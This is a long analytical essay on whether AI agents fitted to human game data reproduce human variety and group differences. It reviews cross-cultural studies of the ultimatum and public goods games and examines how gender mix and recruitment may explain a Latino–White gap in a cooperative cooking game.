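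Training on choices can bring a model's beliefs and actions closer to the human pattern. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, used a game in which 929 American adults played robbers. A queen announced where she had put new security, but she could be lying. Players estimated how likely each of two beaches was to be guarded, then robbed one or neither. The game had eight versions, with different announcements and amounts of treasure.

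In 24.7 per cent of cases, people robbed the beach they thought most likely to be guarded. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did so almost every time. Fine-tuning it on a quarter of the players from all eight versions of the game lowered the rate to about 24 per cent. Fine-tuning it on a quarter of the players from one version, around 30 people, cut the original rate by more than half. The fine-tuned models also gave more than 200 different combinations of beliefs, compared with 19 before fine-tuning and 340 among the real players.

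This is mostly evidence of reproduction, since the models trained on all eight versions had no new version to predict. To see whether the models had learned how people respond to changes in the game, Wang and colleagues repeated the original study's statistical analysis on the simulated data. The human data contained 13 significant relationships, for example between players' beliefs and their decision to give up the robbery. They trained two models on each amount of data, one with a random sample of players and one with ethnic groups balanced as far as possible:

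| Versions of the game in training | Relationships recovered, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One | 0 and 5 |
| Four | 9 and 10 |
| All eight | 7 and 9 |

Data from thirty people was enough to make the simulated answers look more human, but not enough to predict how people respond when the game changes. The best model also produced three significant relationships that did not appear in the human data.

### Human averages without human variety

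Several recent studies compare how language models and people play games. They show that a model can match a group's average while its individual agents behave unlike the group's members.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, recreated a large human experiment with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Hundreds of players sat at the points of a network and chose once per round for all their neighbours. The researchers tried nine models and continued with Llama 4, whose average was the closest to people's. These are the average rates of cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

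| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven network | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Grid, with neighbours changing each round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven network, with neighbours changing each round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The agents' averages were fairly close to people's, partly because the researchers had chosen the model for that reason. But in three of the four networks, the agents differed from each other less than half as much as people did. They also responded differently from people to how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some of the results closer to people's, but did not correct the agents' responses to their neighbours.

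*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models in five kinds of social experiment. In one, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common pool. People typically start by giving about half and then give less. Eight of eleven models gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched people's contributions by the end.

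In another experiment, Bin Tareaf changed the incentives in a game where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the second player gets 40 points for rejecting. The second player then does better by rejecting any offer below 40, but only one model adjusted its threshold correctly. Irrelevant details also affected the results. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

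People also adapt to their partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small models with human data in which players cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners kept changing. One model cooperated every time in both conditions. Another cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50 per cent when partners changed, the opposite of the human pattern. This was a small project with old models, so it is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

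These three studies tested models that had not been fitted to the players' choices. The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant may be partly responsible for how those models behaved, as the title of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) suggests. Fitting can restore much of the missing variety. *Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on MobLab games, personality tests and economics papers. This brought the larger version's choices closer to the human distribution in six of seven game roles. In the dictator game, the distance fell from 25.9 to 6.1. However, the training data contained the same kinds of game, so the result does not show that the variety would carry over to a new one.

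### From individuals to groups

A model that can carry one person's tendencies to a new task can't necessarily do the same for a group, even though a group is a collection of people. As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of the variation between individuals in each of two tasks comes from general generosity, and the rest is specific to the task. People's scores in the two tasks then have a correlation of 0.2. The best prediction for somebody who is one standard deviation above average in the first task is 0.2 standard deviations above average in the second.

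Now suppose that two groups differ by 0.42 standard deviations in the first task, as the players did in the cooking game. A model that predicts every individual as well as possible, without knowing the groups, will predict a gap of 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.08 in the second task. The real gap depends on why the groups differed:

| Source of the gap in the first task | Real gap in the second task | Predicted gap |
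|---|---|---|
| General generosity | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Something specific to the first task, such as experience with video games | 0 | 0.08 |

If the difference between groups carries over in full to the new task, the model's prediction is far too small. This can happen even when the link between tasks is weak for individuals, because the many task-specific influences on them cancel out in a group's average. If the groups don't differ in the new task, the model wrongly predicts a gap. Even good evidence about individuals can't show which case is true.

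Telling the model which group a person belongs to would help only if it had learned how group membership relates to behaviour. Xie and colleagues tested something similar by giving Be.FM a person's race, age and gender and asking for their scores on five personality traits. The predictions had nearly the right spread, but their correlation with people's real scores was only 0.13, so Be.FM had learned hardly anything about which people have which personality. It still did better than the original Llama, whose correlation was 0.03, and demographic details may not reveal much more about personality than Be.FM's predictions did.

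Xie and colleagues also report that Be.FM can infer the characteristics of individuals and populations. They test this by having the model infer demographic details from answers on the personality test, rather than the reverse. Success would show that the model had learned which answers are common in which group, but not that it could predict how a group behaves in a new task.

Of these studies, the one by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing groups directly. They compared the simulated beliefs about the queen's security with those of each ethnic group in their sample. Fine-tuning at least halved the distance for every group, but the match was always best for White participants, even when the training data were balanced. Adding demographic details to the instructions made no meaningful difference. They measured how close the model came to each group, but not whether it reproduced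 the differences between groups, and they used only one game.

The data for a fuller test already exist. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, which includes cross-cultural studies and records nationality. The MobLab data could also be used, because comparing countries' distributions does not require everyone to have played five roles. To match whole distributions instead of individuals, Jackson and colleagues fitted a new mixture of profiles for each game. Researchers could instead fit one mixture to a country's choices in several games, use it to predict that country's choices in a game left out of the fitting, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a mixture fitted to all countries together. If the country's own mixture predicts no better than the common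 one, the model has not carried over anything particular to that country to the new game.

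## Do differences between human groups hold from one task to another?

Differences between human groups hold in some new tasks, and shrink, disappear or reverse in others. When two countries differ in one experiment on cooperation, they differ in the same direction in a similar experiment only a little more often than chance. Differences between small societies have sometimes held from one game to another, but the samples are small.

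Where differences between groups don't hold from one task to another, an agent can learn only so much from a single task, however good the training method is. For example, a town's generous tippers might return no more lost wallets than their neighbours do. An agent that learned from their tipping to expect more returned wallets would be wrong, and a method that transferred the difference more fully would make the error larger.

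### How large the differences are

Until the late 1990s, nearly everyone who played economic games for researchers was a university student, and students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo and Jerusalem played similarly. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's local wages.

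The average offer ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. In industrialised societies it is usually between 40 and 50 per cent. Yet a player's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

Surveys of whole countries give almost the same figure. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) asked people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. They combined the two answers into an altruism score, and differences between countries accounted for 12.3 per cent of its variation. People answer such questions inconsistently, which inflates the variation within countries. Correcting for the level of inconsistency that Falk and colleagues consider typical would raise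 the figure to about 20 to 25 per cent, so most of the variation would still lie within countries.

If societies' averages follow a bell curve, a share of 12 per cent means that two randomly chosen societies typically differ by about 0.42 standard deviations. The Latino and White players of the cooking game differed by the same amount.

Populations with similar averages can also behave very differently. In a public goods game, players decide how much money to put into a common fund. The researchers increase the fund and divide it equally among all the players. Students typically contribute 40 to 60 per cent on average, but most of them give either everything or nothing. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, the average was 54 per cent, but fewer than 7 per cent of players gave everything or nothing. An agent that learned only the average would treat the two populations as the same.

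### Does the same group come out ahead in another game?

Six of the societies that Henrich and colleagues studied played more than one game. Three of them played the dictator game, which allows no rejections. These are the average shares that players offered or contributed:

| Society | Ultimatum game | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 22% | |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | | 20% |
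| Mapuche (Chile) | 34% | 34% | |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 54% | 32% |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 58% | 31% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 65% | |

The five societies that played both the ultimatum game and the public goods game rank in the same order in both. If behaviour in the two games were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is the best evidence in these data that a difference between groups can hold from one task to another.

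This pattern calls for caution, however, because the rules of the public goods game varied from place to place. The same researchers also usually ran all the games in a society, so anything about the researchers that encouraged generosity could have affected every game. American students don't fit the pattern. Students at one university offered 48 per cent in the ultimatum game, as much as the Aché, but students at another contributed only 43 per cent in the public goods game, less than the Tsimane.

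The results are more mixed for the dictator game. The Orma were 11 points ahead of the Hadza in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. They were 7 points ahead of the Tsimane in the ultimatum game but 1 point behind in the dictator game. The Tsimane's lead over the Hadza grew from 4 points in the ultimatum game to 12 in the dictator game.

Fear of rejection may explain that last change. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 ultimatum offers that were worth 20 per cent or less, while the Tsimane accepted every offer they received. A Hadza player therefore had a selfish reason to offer more in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. Chance could also explain gaps of a few points. But if fear raised the Hadza's offers, an agent trained on ultimatum games would underestimate how differently the two peoples give when their offers can't be rejected.

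Comparing many countries allows a firmer test. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) gave more than 50,000 people in 125 countries the same choice between $100 and $70, adjusted for local prices. If a participant and an anonymous partner from the same country both chose $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. In most countries, participants had a small chance of actually receiving the money. The share who chose $70 ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to over 90 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan.

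The spread between countries was four times what chance would produce, so sampling noise accounts for only about a sixteenth of the variance in the countries' rates. Andre and colleagues could therefore check whether the countries that cooperated most in their experiment had also done so in earlier ones. Romano and colleagues had run an online prisoner's dilemma with about 18,000 people in 42 countries. Herrmann and colleagues had run public goods games with students in 15 countries, 13 of which were also in Andre and colleagues' experiment.

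Falk and colleagues similarly compared their altruism score with their own measure of willingness to return favours, and with a World Values Survey question about doing something for the good of society.

A correlation *r* between two measures can be converted into the chance that a country ahead of another on one measure is also ahead on the other. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance is

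1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

which is 50 per cent when the measures are unrelated. For the experiments and for blood donation, the correlations below come from the share of variance that Andre and colleagues report:

| Measures | Countries | Correlation | Same country ahead on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and returning favours, in one survey | 76 | 0.71 | 75% |
| Climate experiment and blood donation | 113 | 0.61 | 71% |
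| Climate experiment and students' public goods games | 13 | 0.37 | 62% |
| Climate experiment and online prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 0.29 | 59% |
| Altruism in two different surveys | 35 | 0.20 | 56% |

The two highest correlations are the hardest to interpret. The same people answered the questions about altruism and favours, so a national habit of answering enthusiastically would raise both scores. Blood donation depends on hospitals as well as willing donors, and richer countries also cooperated more in the climate experiment (a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of income per head), so wealth may have raised both donation and cooperation.

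The comparisons between experiments most closely resemble an agent applying what it learned in one game to another. An agent that learned from one experiment which of two countries cooperates more would be right about the other experiment roughly six times in ten. It would be right more often when the two countries differ more in how much they cooperate.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the climate experiment sampled the general public and the earlier ones did not. But when Andre and colleagues restricted their data to young people with at least a secondary education, the correlation with the online experiment rose only from 0.29 to 0.33.

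### Do countries differ at all?

In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers in 70 societies. After they adjusted for ten features of the studies' design, very little variation between societies remained, and sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of it. Their estimates for individual countries are also almost unrelated to the results of the climate experiment.

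Andre and colleagues attribute the conflict to method. About 85 per cent of the earlier studies used groups such as students, who don't represent their country, and 80 per cent used Western samples. The rules also varied widely between studies, and a statistical adjustment may not remove the effects of that variation.

Both results could still be right. If countries differ mainly in how people react to particular tasks, a study that gives everyone the same task will find clear differences, but most of them will cancel out in an average over hundreds of tasks. In the climate experiment, for example, people's choices may reflect what they think of charities or of global warming, and giving up $30 takes a larger share of a poor person's income. This explanation fits the weak correlations between experiments, but so does the simpler one that students from different countries are more alike than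 other people from those countries are.

### Familiar customs in unfamiliar games

People may interpret an unfamiliar game by comparing it to something they know, and the comparison can differ between societies. The Orma immediately likened the public goods game to a *harambee*, a local collection for a project such as a school or a road. They called it "the harambee game", and a quarter of them gave everything they had. In Lamalera, where a designated person carefully divides each whale among the hunters and the community, 63 per cent of players offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more.

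The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea also often offered more than half, but recipients often turned these offers down. In both societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who can later demand repayment in an unwelcome form. An agent that interpreted the offers as pure kindness, or the refusals as spite, would have learned the wrong reward even though its records of the behaviour were accurate.

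Henrich and colleagues matched these customs to the results afterwards, and a society with many customs will usually have one that fits. Before analysing the data, they also ranked the societies on how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating with non-relatives and on how much people take part in markets and larger social units. The two rankings together explained 47 per cent of the variance in average offers in the ultimatum game. This is stronger evidence that how people play the game reflects their everyday lives, although the rankings depend on the researchers' judgment and cover few societies.

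An experimenter can also change how a game is described without changing its rules, as Cronk did in his trust game with Maasai men. Henrich and colleagues report that some changes of this kind, such as calling one player a seller who sets a price, move students' average ultimatum offer by about 10 per cent of the money. That is much less than the gap between the most and least generous of the 15 societies, but it equals the gap between the Orma and the Mapuche.

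Two groups can still behave differently when a task is presented to them in the same way. Before the games in Ecuador, the researcher John Patton invited both the Achuar and the Quichua to a *minga*, the local name for a cooperative work gathering. The two peoples live side by side and often intermarry. The game paired players at random, so both groups faced the same risk of rejection. The Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent, though each group had only about 15 players.

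People's beliefs about what is right also affect how much they share. ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019) describes a study in which children from several societies shared more after hearing that the generous option was right, and less after hearing that the selfish option was right. The effect became stronger at around ages 8 to 10. A gap between two groups could therefore change if a new task brings a different rule to mind. The bridge and the calls for help in the cooking game may have brought a rule about sharing to mind, but the agents' donation task has no such cues.

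### Which group does a difference belong to?

Researchers can also draw the boundaries of a group in the wrong place. The Hadza's average offer in the ultimatum game was 33 per cent, but it was 40 per cent in their largest camp and 27 per cent in four smaller ones. People move freely between these camps. Among the Tsimane, a person's village was the best predictor of how they played both the ultimatum game and the public goods game, but the village's size and distance from the nearest market town made no difference.

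Groups with different languages or cultures can also play the ultimatum game similarly. The Au and the Gnau can't understand each other's languages, yet both made unusually generous offers and both rejected such offers. Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols, whose histories and cultures differ greatly, played in much the same way as each other.

Small communities can differ by far more than whole societies do. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports a game in which 290 people from 18 camps decided how much rice to keep and how much to give away. The average share kept ranged from 27 per cent in one camp to 100 per cent in another, and 43 per cent of the variation lay between camps. By the same conversion as before, two random camps would typically differ by almost one standard deviation. People gave away much more in camps with stable membership than in camps whose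 membership had changed.

In 2011, Lamba and Mace compared villages within one ethnic group and argued that demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation. They also criticised the earlier work for mostly sampling one community per society. Researchers who visit only one village can't tell whether the behaviour they measure is typical of the society or specific to that village.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* that the new results extend rather than contradict their own findings. In the shorter published letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, they point out that 8 of the 15 original sites included several communities, as did 11 of the 16 sites in a later round. Lamba and Mace answered that researchers need to measure variation at several levels.

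The reply corrects the account of the sampling, but at the other seven original sites nobody can tell whether a result reflects the village or the whole society. Both sides accept that villages of the same people can differ. An agent that learned from one village may therefore be wrong about another village of the same people, even if the task stays the same.

A test of transfer requires data from many communities on several tasks, and few studies combine the two. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* describes one that does, in which 720 people from 36 villages played dictator, public goods and resource-sharing games. Researchers could use such data to fit an agent to each village's play in one game and check its predictions against the same village's play in the others.

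### Are generous people generous everywhere?

Individuals show some consistency. In all 76 countries of the Global Preferences Survey, people's altruism scores correlated with their willingness to return favours. *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences*, an earlier paper by Falk, Becker and colleagues from the same project, reports that people's stated preferences also predict their behaviour outside the survey, including how they treat others. But respondents described that behaviour themselves, so a person who likes to appear kind could score highly on both measures.

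People's answers to the same question on two occasions typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6, so the link between their behaviour in different tasks can't be very strong. In Asano and colleagues' twelve-task experiment, a record of someone's earlier choices improved predictions only slightly, which suggests that the link is weaker still.

In the 15 small-scale societies, the traits associated with generosity often changed with the game. Among the Hadza, only women made larger ultimatum game offers in larger camps, but in the dictator game only men gave more in larger camps. Less educated Tsimane offered slightly more in the ultimatum game but contributed no more in the public goods game. Researchers who look for many such patterns will find some by chance, so no single one is strong evidence. Still, Henrich and colleagues found that no personal trait, including age, sex, wealth and schooling,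 consistently predicted how people played.

A group's average could in principle be more stable across tasks than its individual members are, but the correlations between countries suggest this advantage is often small. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a custom or belief that the whole group shares but that matters in only one of the tasks.

### Should Latino and White Americans differ?

Oliveira and colleagues based their prediction for the cooking game on research about collectivism (the tendency to put the group first) and research about children. The research on children includes a study by Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff of whether infants give food away when they are hungry.

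It is doubtful that collectivism makes people kinder to strangers, and the other chef in the game was an anonymous stranger. Someone who puts the group first may be especially generous to family and friends but no more generous than average to anyone else. Andre and colleagues found that people in more individualist countries cooperated more with strangers, and that people cooperated less in countries where family ties had historically been tight. Spadaro and colleagues tested a range of proposed influences on cooperation, including cultural values such as collectivism, and found that none explained differences between societies. Both studies compared countries, so they can't settle how two groups within the United States behave, but neither supports the prediction that the more collectivist group will be kinder to strangers.

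Latin American collectivism may also be unusual. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Krys and colleagues on why collectivist societies in Latin America "foster independent selves". This fits poorly with the idea that Latinos help more because they see themselves as more interdependent.

The study of infants is more relevant because it involved an act of giving. But giving food to someone is a different task from leaving onions on a counter in a timed game, and infants are not adults. In the study that ASU News describes, differences between societies in children's generous choices did not appear until about age 8 to 10. Both findings can be true if group differences depend on what children have to give and to whom, but then the infants' behaviour is a weak guide to what adults will do in a kitchen game.

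The earlier evidence is also not fully independent of the cooking-game study. Oliveira and colleagues write that their result "fits nicely" with three earlier works, one of which is by Barragan and Meltzoff, who both worked on the cooking-game study. That work reviews research on how Latin American children learn to help others. The other two are about collectivism.

The Global Preferences Survey found a difference in altruism in the opposite direction from the cooking game. Falk and colleagues report an average altruism score of 0.26 for the United States, Canada and Australia, and −0.05 for a group of 13 countries that they label South America but that also includes Mexico and parts of Central America. The gap of 0.31 standard deviations is a little smaller than the one in the cooking game.

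This does not show that Latino Americans are less altruistic than White Americans. People who emigrate may differ from those who stay, their children grow up in another country, and the American average includes Latinos. The questions about good causes may also give higher scores to countries where organised charities are common, and would not count the help people give to neighbours and relatives.

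Even so, the survey's question about donating part of a windfall looks more like the agents' donation task than the cooking game does. If the international pattern also held among Americans, White participants would donate more than Latino participants, and the agents would have the direction of the difference wrong. They would have it right if the pattern from the cooking game held instead. The published evidence doesn't strongly favour either outcome.

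A study could test both whether the difference holds across tasks and whether collectivism explains it. Latino and White participants could share onions, donate money and give up time, sometimes to help a stranger and sometimes to help a friend or relative. If collectivism explains the difference, it should be largest when participants help friends or relatives. An agent trained only on help between strangers would then underestimate the difference in those cases.

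## Is a learned difference cultural, or does it come from who was sampled and how?

The published data can't show that the difference between the Latino and White players of the cooking game is cultural. Perhaps a quarter of the difference arose because the White sample contained far more women. A difference remained after Oliveira and colleagues adjusted for gender, age and politics, but the samples may also have differed in education, income and other ways the article doesn't report.

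### What "caused by culture" could mean

Lonati, Lalive and Efferson (2024), in *Identifying culture as cause*, define culture much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, as something that people learn from others in their group. They explain how culture can be a cause by comparing it to a headache pill, whose effect is the difference between how someone feels after taking it and how the same person would have felt without it. Similarly, a custom affects how much a player shares if the same player would have shared a different amount after growing up with another custom. Nobody can observe both versions of one life, so researchers compare groups and have to assume that each group behaves as the other would have if it had grown up with the same custom.

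If a Latino player had grown up in a White family, she would have learned different customs, but her parents might also have earned more, sent her to a different school and lived in the United States longer. "Caused by culture" could mean the combined effect of all these changes on how much she shares, or only the effect of the customs, with income, schooling and migration history held fixed.

Oliveira and colleagues define culture as the "values, norms, and behaviors shared by a social group", which would include a habit that people share only because they are all short of money. Lonati and colleagues' narrower definition would exclude that habit unless people learned it from each other. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about the cooking game and still disagree about whether the difference is cultural. Anyone who claims that the agent has learned a cultural value needs the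 narrower definition, but a company that wants an agent to behave like the people in a neighbourhood needs it to learn the whole difference, whatever produced it.

Researchers often try to isolate culture by adjusting for everything else they have measured. A causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what, makes it clear why this can go wrong:

- group → customs → sharing
- group → customs → political views → sharing
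- group → income → sharing

Suppose these routes add 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 onions per soup, for a total gap of 0.10. Customs account for 0.08 of it, 0.05 directly and 0.03 by shaping people's politics. Adjusting for income correctly gives 0.08 as the effect of customs. Adjusting for politics as well lowers the estimate to 0.05, because it removes the part of that effect that runs through politics. Schooling is especially hard to place in such a diagram, since it affects what people earn but also teaches them how to treat others.

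Lonati and colleagues also warn against causes that are too vague. "Resting" might cure a headache, but it could mean closing one's eyes for two minutes or staying in bed for two days, which may have different effects. "Being Latino" is at least as broad, because it covers both a recent migrant from Bolivia and a Texan whose family arrived generations ago. A claim about one custom, such as "whoever has the easier job should help", is much easier to test.

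### How much of the gap is due to gender?

Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White players and 51.8 per cent of the Latino players, and men tended to share more. The White average would therefore have been lower than the Latino average even if White and Latino players of the same gender had shared the same amount. This is a *composition effect*, a difference between groups caused by different mixes of people in the samples.

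If men in both groups share *g* more onions per soup than women do, the composition effect is

(0.779 − 0.518) × *g* = 0.261 × *g*.

The size of *g* is unclear. The article's appendix describes men as "about 10% more" altruistic but doesn't give the units. It also describes the effect of gender as double the size of the difference between the cultural groups. There are at least three ways to read this:

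| Reading of the appendix | *g* | Part of the 0.10 gap due to gender | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men share a tenth more than the average player | 0.02 | 5% | 0.095 |
| Men share 0.10 more onions per soup | 0.10 | 26% | 0.074 |
| The gender gap is twice the group gap | 0.20 | 52% | 0.048 |

A footnote in the preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8 per cent of the variance in sharing. Gender and group membership alone would explain about 17 per cent if *g* were 0.20, well above the reported total, but about 7 per cent if *g* were 0.10. If the footnote refers to Round 1, gender therefore probably accounts for no more than about 30 per cent of the gap. The word "double" may refer to variance explained, because with a *g* of 0.10, gender would explain nearly twice as much variance as group membership.

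Oliveira and colleagues report that Latino players were still significantly more generous after these adjustments. They don't publish the size of the adjusted difference, but gender alone doesn't explain the result.

To train the agents, Oliveira and colleagues describe splitting the game records by group label, but they mention no adjustment for gender or anything else. The agent trained on White players therefore learned mostly from women, while the agent trained on Latino players learned from women and men in nearly equal numbers. Gender probably explains some of the difference between the agents.

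This matters even to a company that doesn't care what causes the difference. If *g* is 0.10, a White community with equal numbers of women and men would share about 0.17 onions per soup, not the 0.14 in the sample. An agent that matched the sample would share too few onions for that community.

The researchers could also have split the same records by gender and trained a "male" agent and a "female" one. If *g* is about 0.10, they would differ about as much as the published pair does. The training would not show whether women and men had learned different customs or differed for another reason, such as experience with video games.

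### Other differences between the samples

Gender is only the difference that is easiest to check. These are some of the others:

| Possible difference | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Age | Latino players averaged 30.1 years and White players 30.8 |
| Politics | Latino players: 55% left, 21% centre, 25% right. White players: 43% left, 41% centre, 16% right |
| Education | Recorded, but no figures for each group |
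| Recruitment platform | 203 players from Prolific, 59 from Positly and 38 from MTurk, but no figures for each group |
| Income, language, birthplace and gaming experience | Nothing |

Age can hardly explain the gap, because the groups' average ages are so close. Politics might explain some of it, since the White sample had about twice the proportion of centrists. Oliveira and colleagues found that among players who had received help, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than centrists did. But the agents learned from Round 1, where the researchers report no such pattern. The researchers also adjusted for politics when they checked the group difference, but if political views come partly from culture, that adjustment may have removed some of the cultural difference they wanted to measure.

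The formula for gender also works for the recruitment platforms. If Prolific supplied 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other, and its users shared 0.10 more onions per soup than other players, the groups would differ by 0.02 onions per soup. We can't tell from the published figures whether anything like this happened, but the researchers could easily check, because they know which platform each player came from.

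The players chose their own group labels. Someone with one Mexican grandparent might choose either label, and people who feel close to their family's traditions may be more likely to call themselves Latino. Lonati and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which people who already behave alike may choose to join the same group. The label would then partly reflect a person's attachment to a culture, and the sample would miss people with the same ancestry who no longer used the label.

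The preprint explains that the researchers recruited only people living in the United States to control for other characteristics of a society. This strengthens the design, because both groups live under the same national laws and use the same currency, so these can't explain the gap. Lonati and colleagues recommend a related design, the "epidemiological approach", which compares people of different cultural origins who live in the same place. Recruiting within one country doesn't equalise incomes, neighbourhoods or experiences of discrimination, all of which can differ between ethnic groups there.

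The gap also persisted as the sample grew. Oliveira and colleagues chose their sample size after estimating the effect in the first 100 participants. Cohen's *f*, which compares the spread of the group averages with the spread within groups, was 0.18 in those 100, and the published test statistic implies about 0.20 for all 300. The early result was therefore probably not a fluke. But recruiting more people in the same way would repeat any recruitment bias, so the larger sample doesn't help to identify the cause.

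### How recruitment and payment can shape a difference

Recruitment can create a difference between samples from two equally generous populations. Suppose half the people in each population are helpful and share 0.3 onions per soup, while the rest share 0.1, so both populations average 0.2. In the first population, people join the research platform mainly because they like to help, so 6 per cent of the helpful people join and 2 per cent of the others. In the second, people join because they need the money, and 6 per cent of each group joins. The first sample is then 75 per cent helpful people and averages 0.25 onions shared per soup, while the second is 50 per cent helpful people and averages 0.20.

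In this example, a gap half the size of the real study's would appear even if the populations did not differ. Adjusting for gender or age would not remove it, because the samples differ in people's reasons for joining. Lonati and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar problem of an unrepresentative sample. A sample of students may give a correct result that holds only for students. But if joining the study depends on both group membership and generosity, the comparison can be wrong even for the people in the sample.

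Recruitment can also hide a difference. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) used World Values Survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries. People with more education were culturally closer to Western countries, but people with higher incomes were not. Studies that rely on students and online workers, who tend to be highly educated, will therefore make countries look more alike than they are. If something similar happens within the United States, the Latino players may have resembled the White players more than other Latinos would, and the true gap could be larger than the one in the game.

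Players recruited through Prolific for the cooking game received a flat $2 for about ten minutes' work, so being generous didn't reduce their pay. *Experimenting with Social Norms*, a book about economic games in many societies, explains why its researchers had participants play for real money. Real stakes attract a wider range of participants, focus their attention on the task and discourage "cheap talk", in which people claim a generosity that costs them nothing.

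Helping in the cooking game took effort, so players' choices had some stakes even though their pay was flat. Flat pay can't produce a gap between groups by itself if it affects everyone equally, but it can let another difference produce one. If players in one group cared more about their score, they would give away fewer onions even if they were just as willing as the other group to give away money. Paying for each soup would give everyone a reason to care about the score, which might shrink that difference.

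### Making the samples comparable

One remedy is *matching*, which compares people from the two groups who are alike in other respects. The cooking study had 57 Latino women, 148 White women, 53 Latino men and 42 White men. Researchers could pair Latino and White players of the same gender, which would give 57 pairs of women and 42 pairs of men, and leave out 91 White women and 11 Latino men.

Matching becomes difficult as the number of traits grows. Two genders, three political positions, three platforms and two levels of education give 36 combinations. With 110 Latino players, each combination would have about three on average, and some would probably have nobody from one of the groups. Lonati and colleagues explain that researchers then have to fill the gaps with a statistical model, so the answer depends on whether that model is right. Even perfect matching balances only the recorded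 traits.

*Reweighting* keeps everyone but counts some people more than others. To make the White sample represent a population that is half women, each woman would count as 0.5/0.779 = 0.64 of a person and each man as 0.5/0.221 = 2.26. The average would then rely heavily on 42 men, so the weighted average of all 190 White players would be only about as precise as an unweighted average of 131.

The researchers could also use the same weights to train the agents. The algorithm compares how often people and the agent reach each situation, so they would only need to multiply each player's contribution by that player's weight. If the agent trained on Latino players were still more generous, gender could not be the reason, unless men and women differ in ways the weights don't account for.

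Researchers have to decide which population the weights should represent. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) advises them to define the populations and the quantity they want to compare before they collect data, and then to draw a causal diagram that marks where the populations differ. The diagram helps them decide which traits to measure. This advice draws on a framework by Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022).

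The choice can change the result, as some invented averages show:

| | Women | Men | Average with the study's gender mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| White players | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Latino players | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If both groups were half women, the gap between them would be 0.08. If both were 78 per cent women, like the White sample, it would be about 0.05. Both figures are correct, but for different populations. They differ because the gender difference in sharing is larger among the Latino players. The simple formula for the composition effect assumes that this difference is the same in both groups. The study's appendix charts sharing by gender and group, but a full answer would also need figures for the people an agent is supposed to serve.

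Researchers must also decide whether both groups should have the same mix of people, such as the same ages. They should usually match ages if they want to isolate culture, because otherwise a difference between young and old people could look like a cultural one. To predict how two real communities behave, they should use each community's actual ages, even if one is much younger.

*A causal inference framework for poststratification* sets out when reweighting works. Among people who share the traits used for weighting, joining the study must be unrelated to the outcome. The sample can still differ from the population in some ways. The research platform example didn't meet this condition, because helpful people in one population were more likely to join. No test on the sample itself can confirm the condition, since the sample contains no information about people who didn't join.

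### Measuring the cultural cause

To test whether a custom explains the gap, researchers should measure it. Oliveira and colleagues based their prediction partly on collectivism but report no measure of it for their players. They could have asked each player whether the chef with the easier kitchen ought to help, and whether other people in the player's community would think so.

The part of the gap due to such a rule is

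difference in how many people hold the rule × effect of the rule on sharing.

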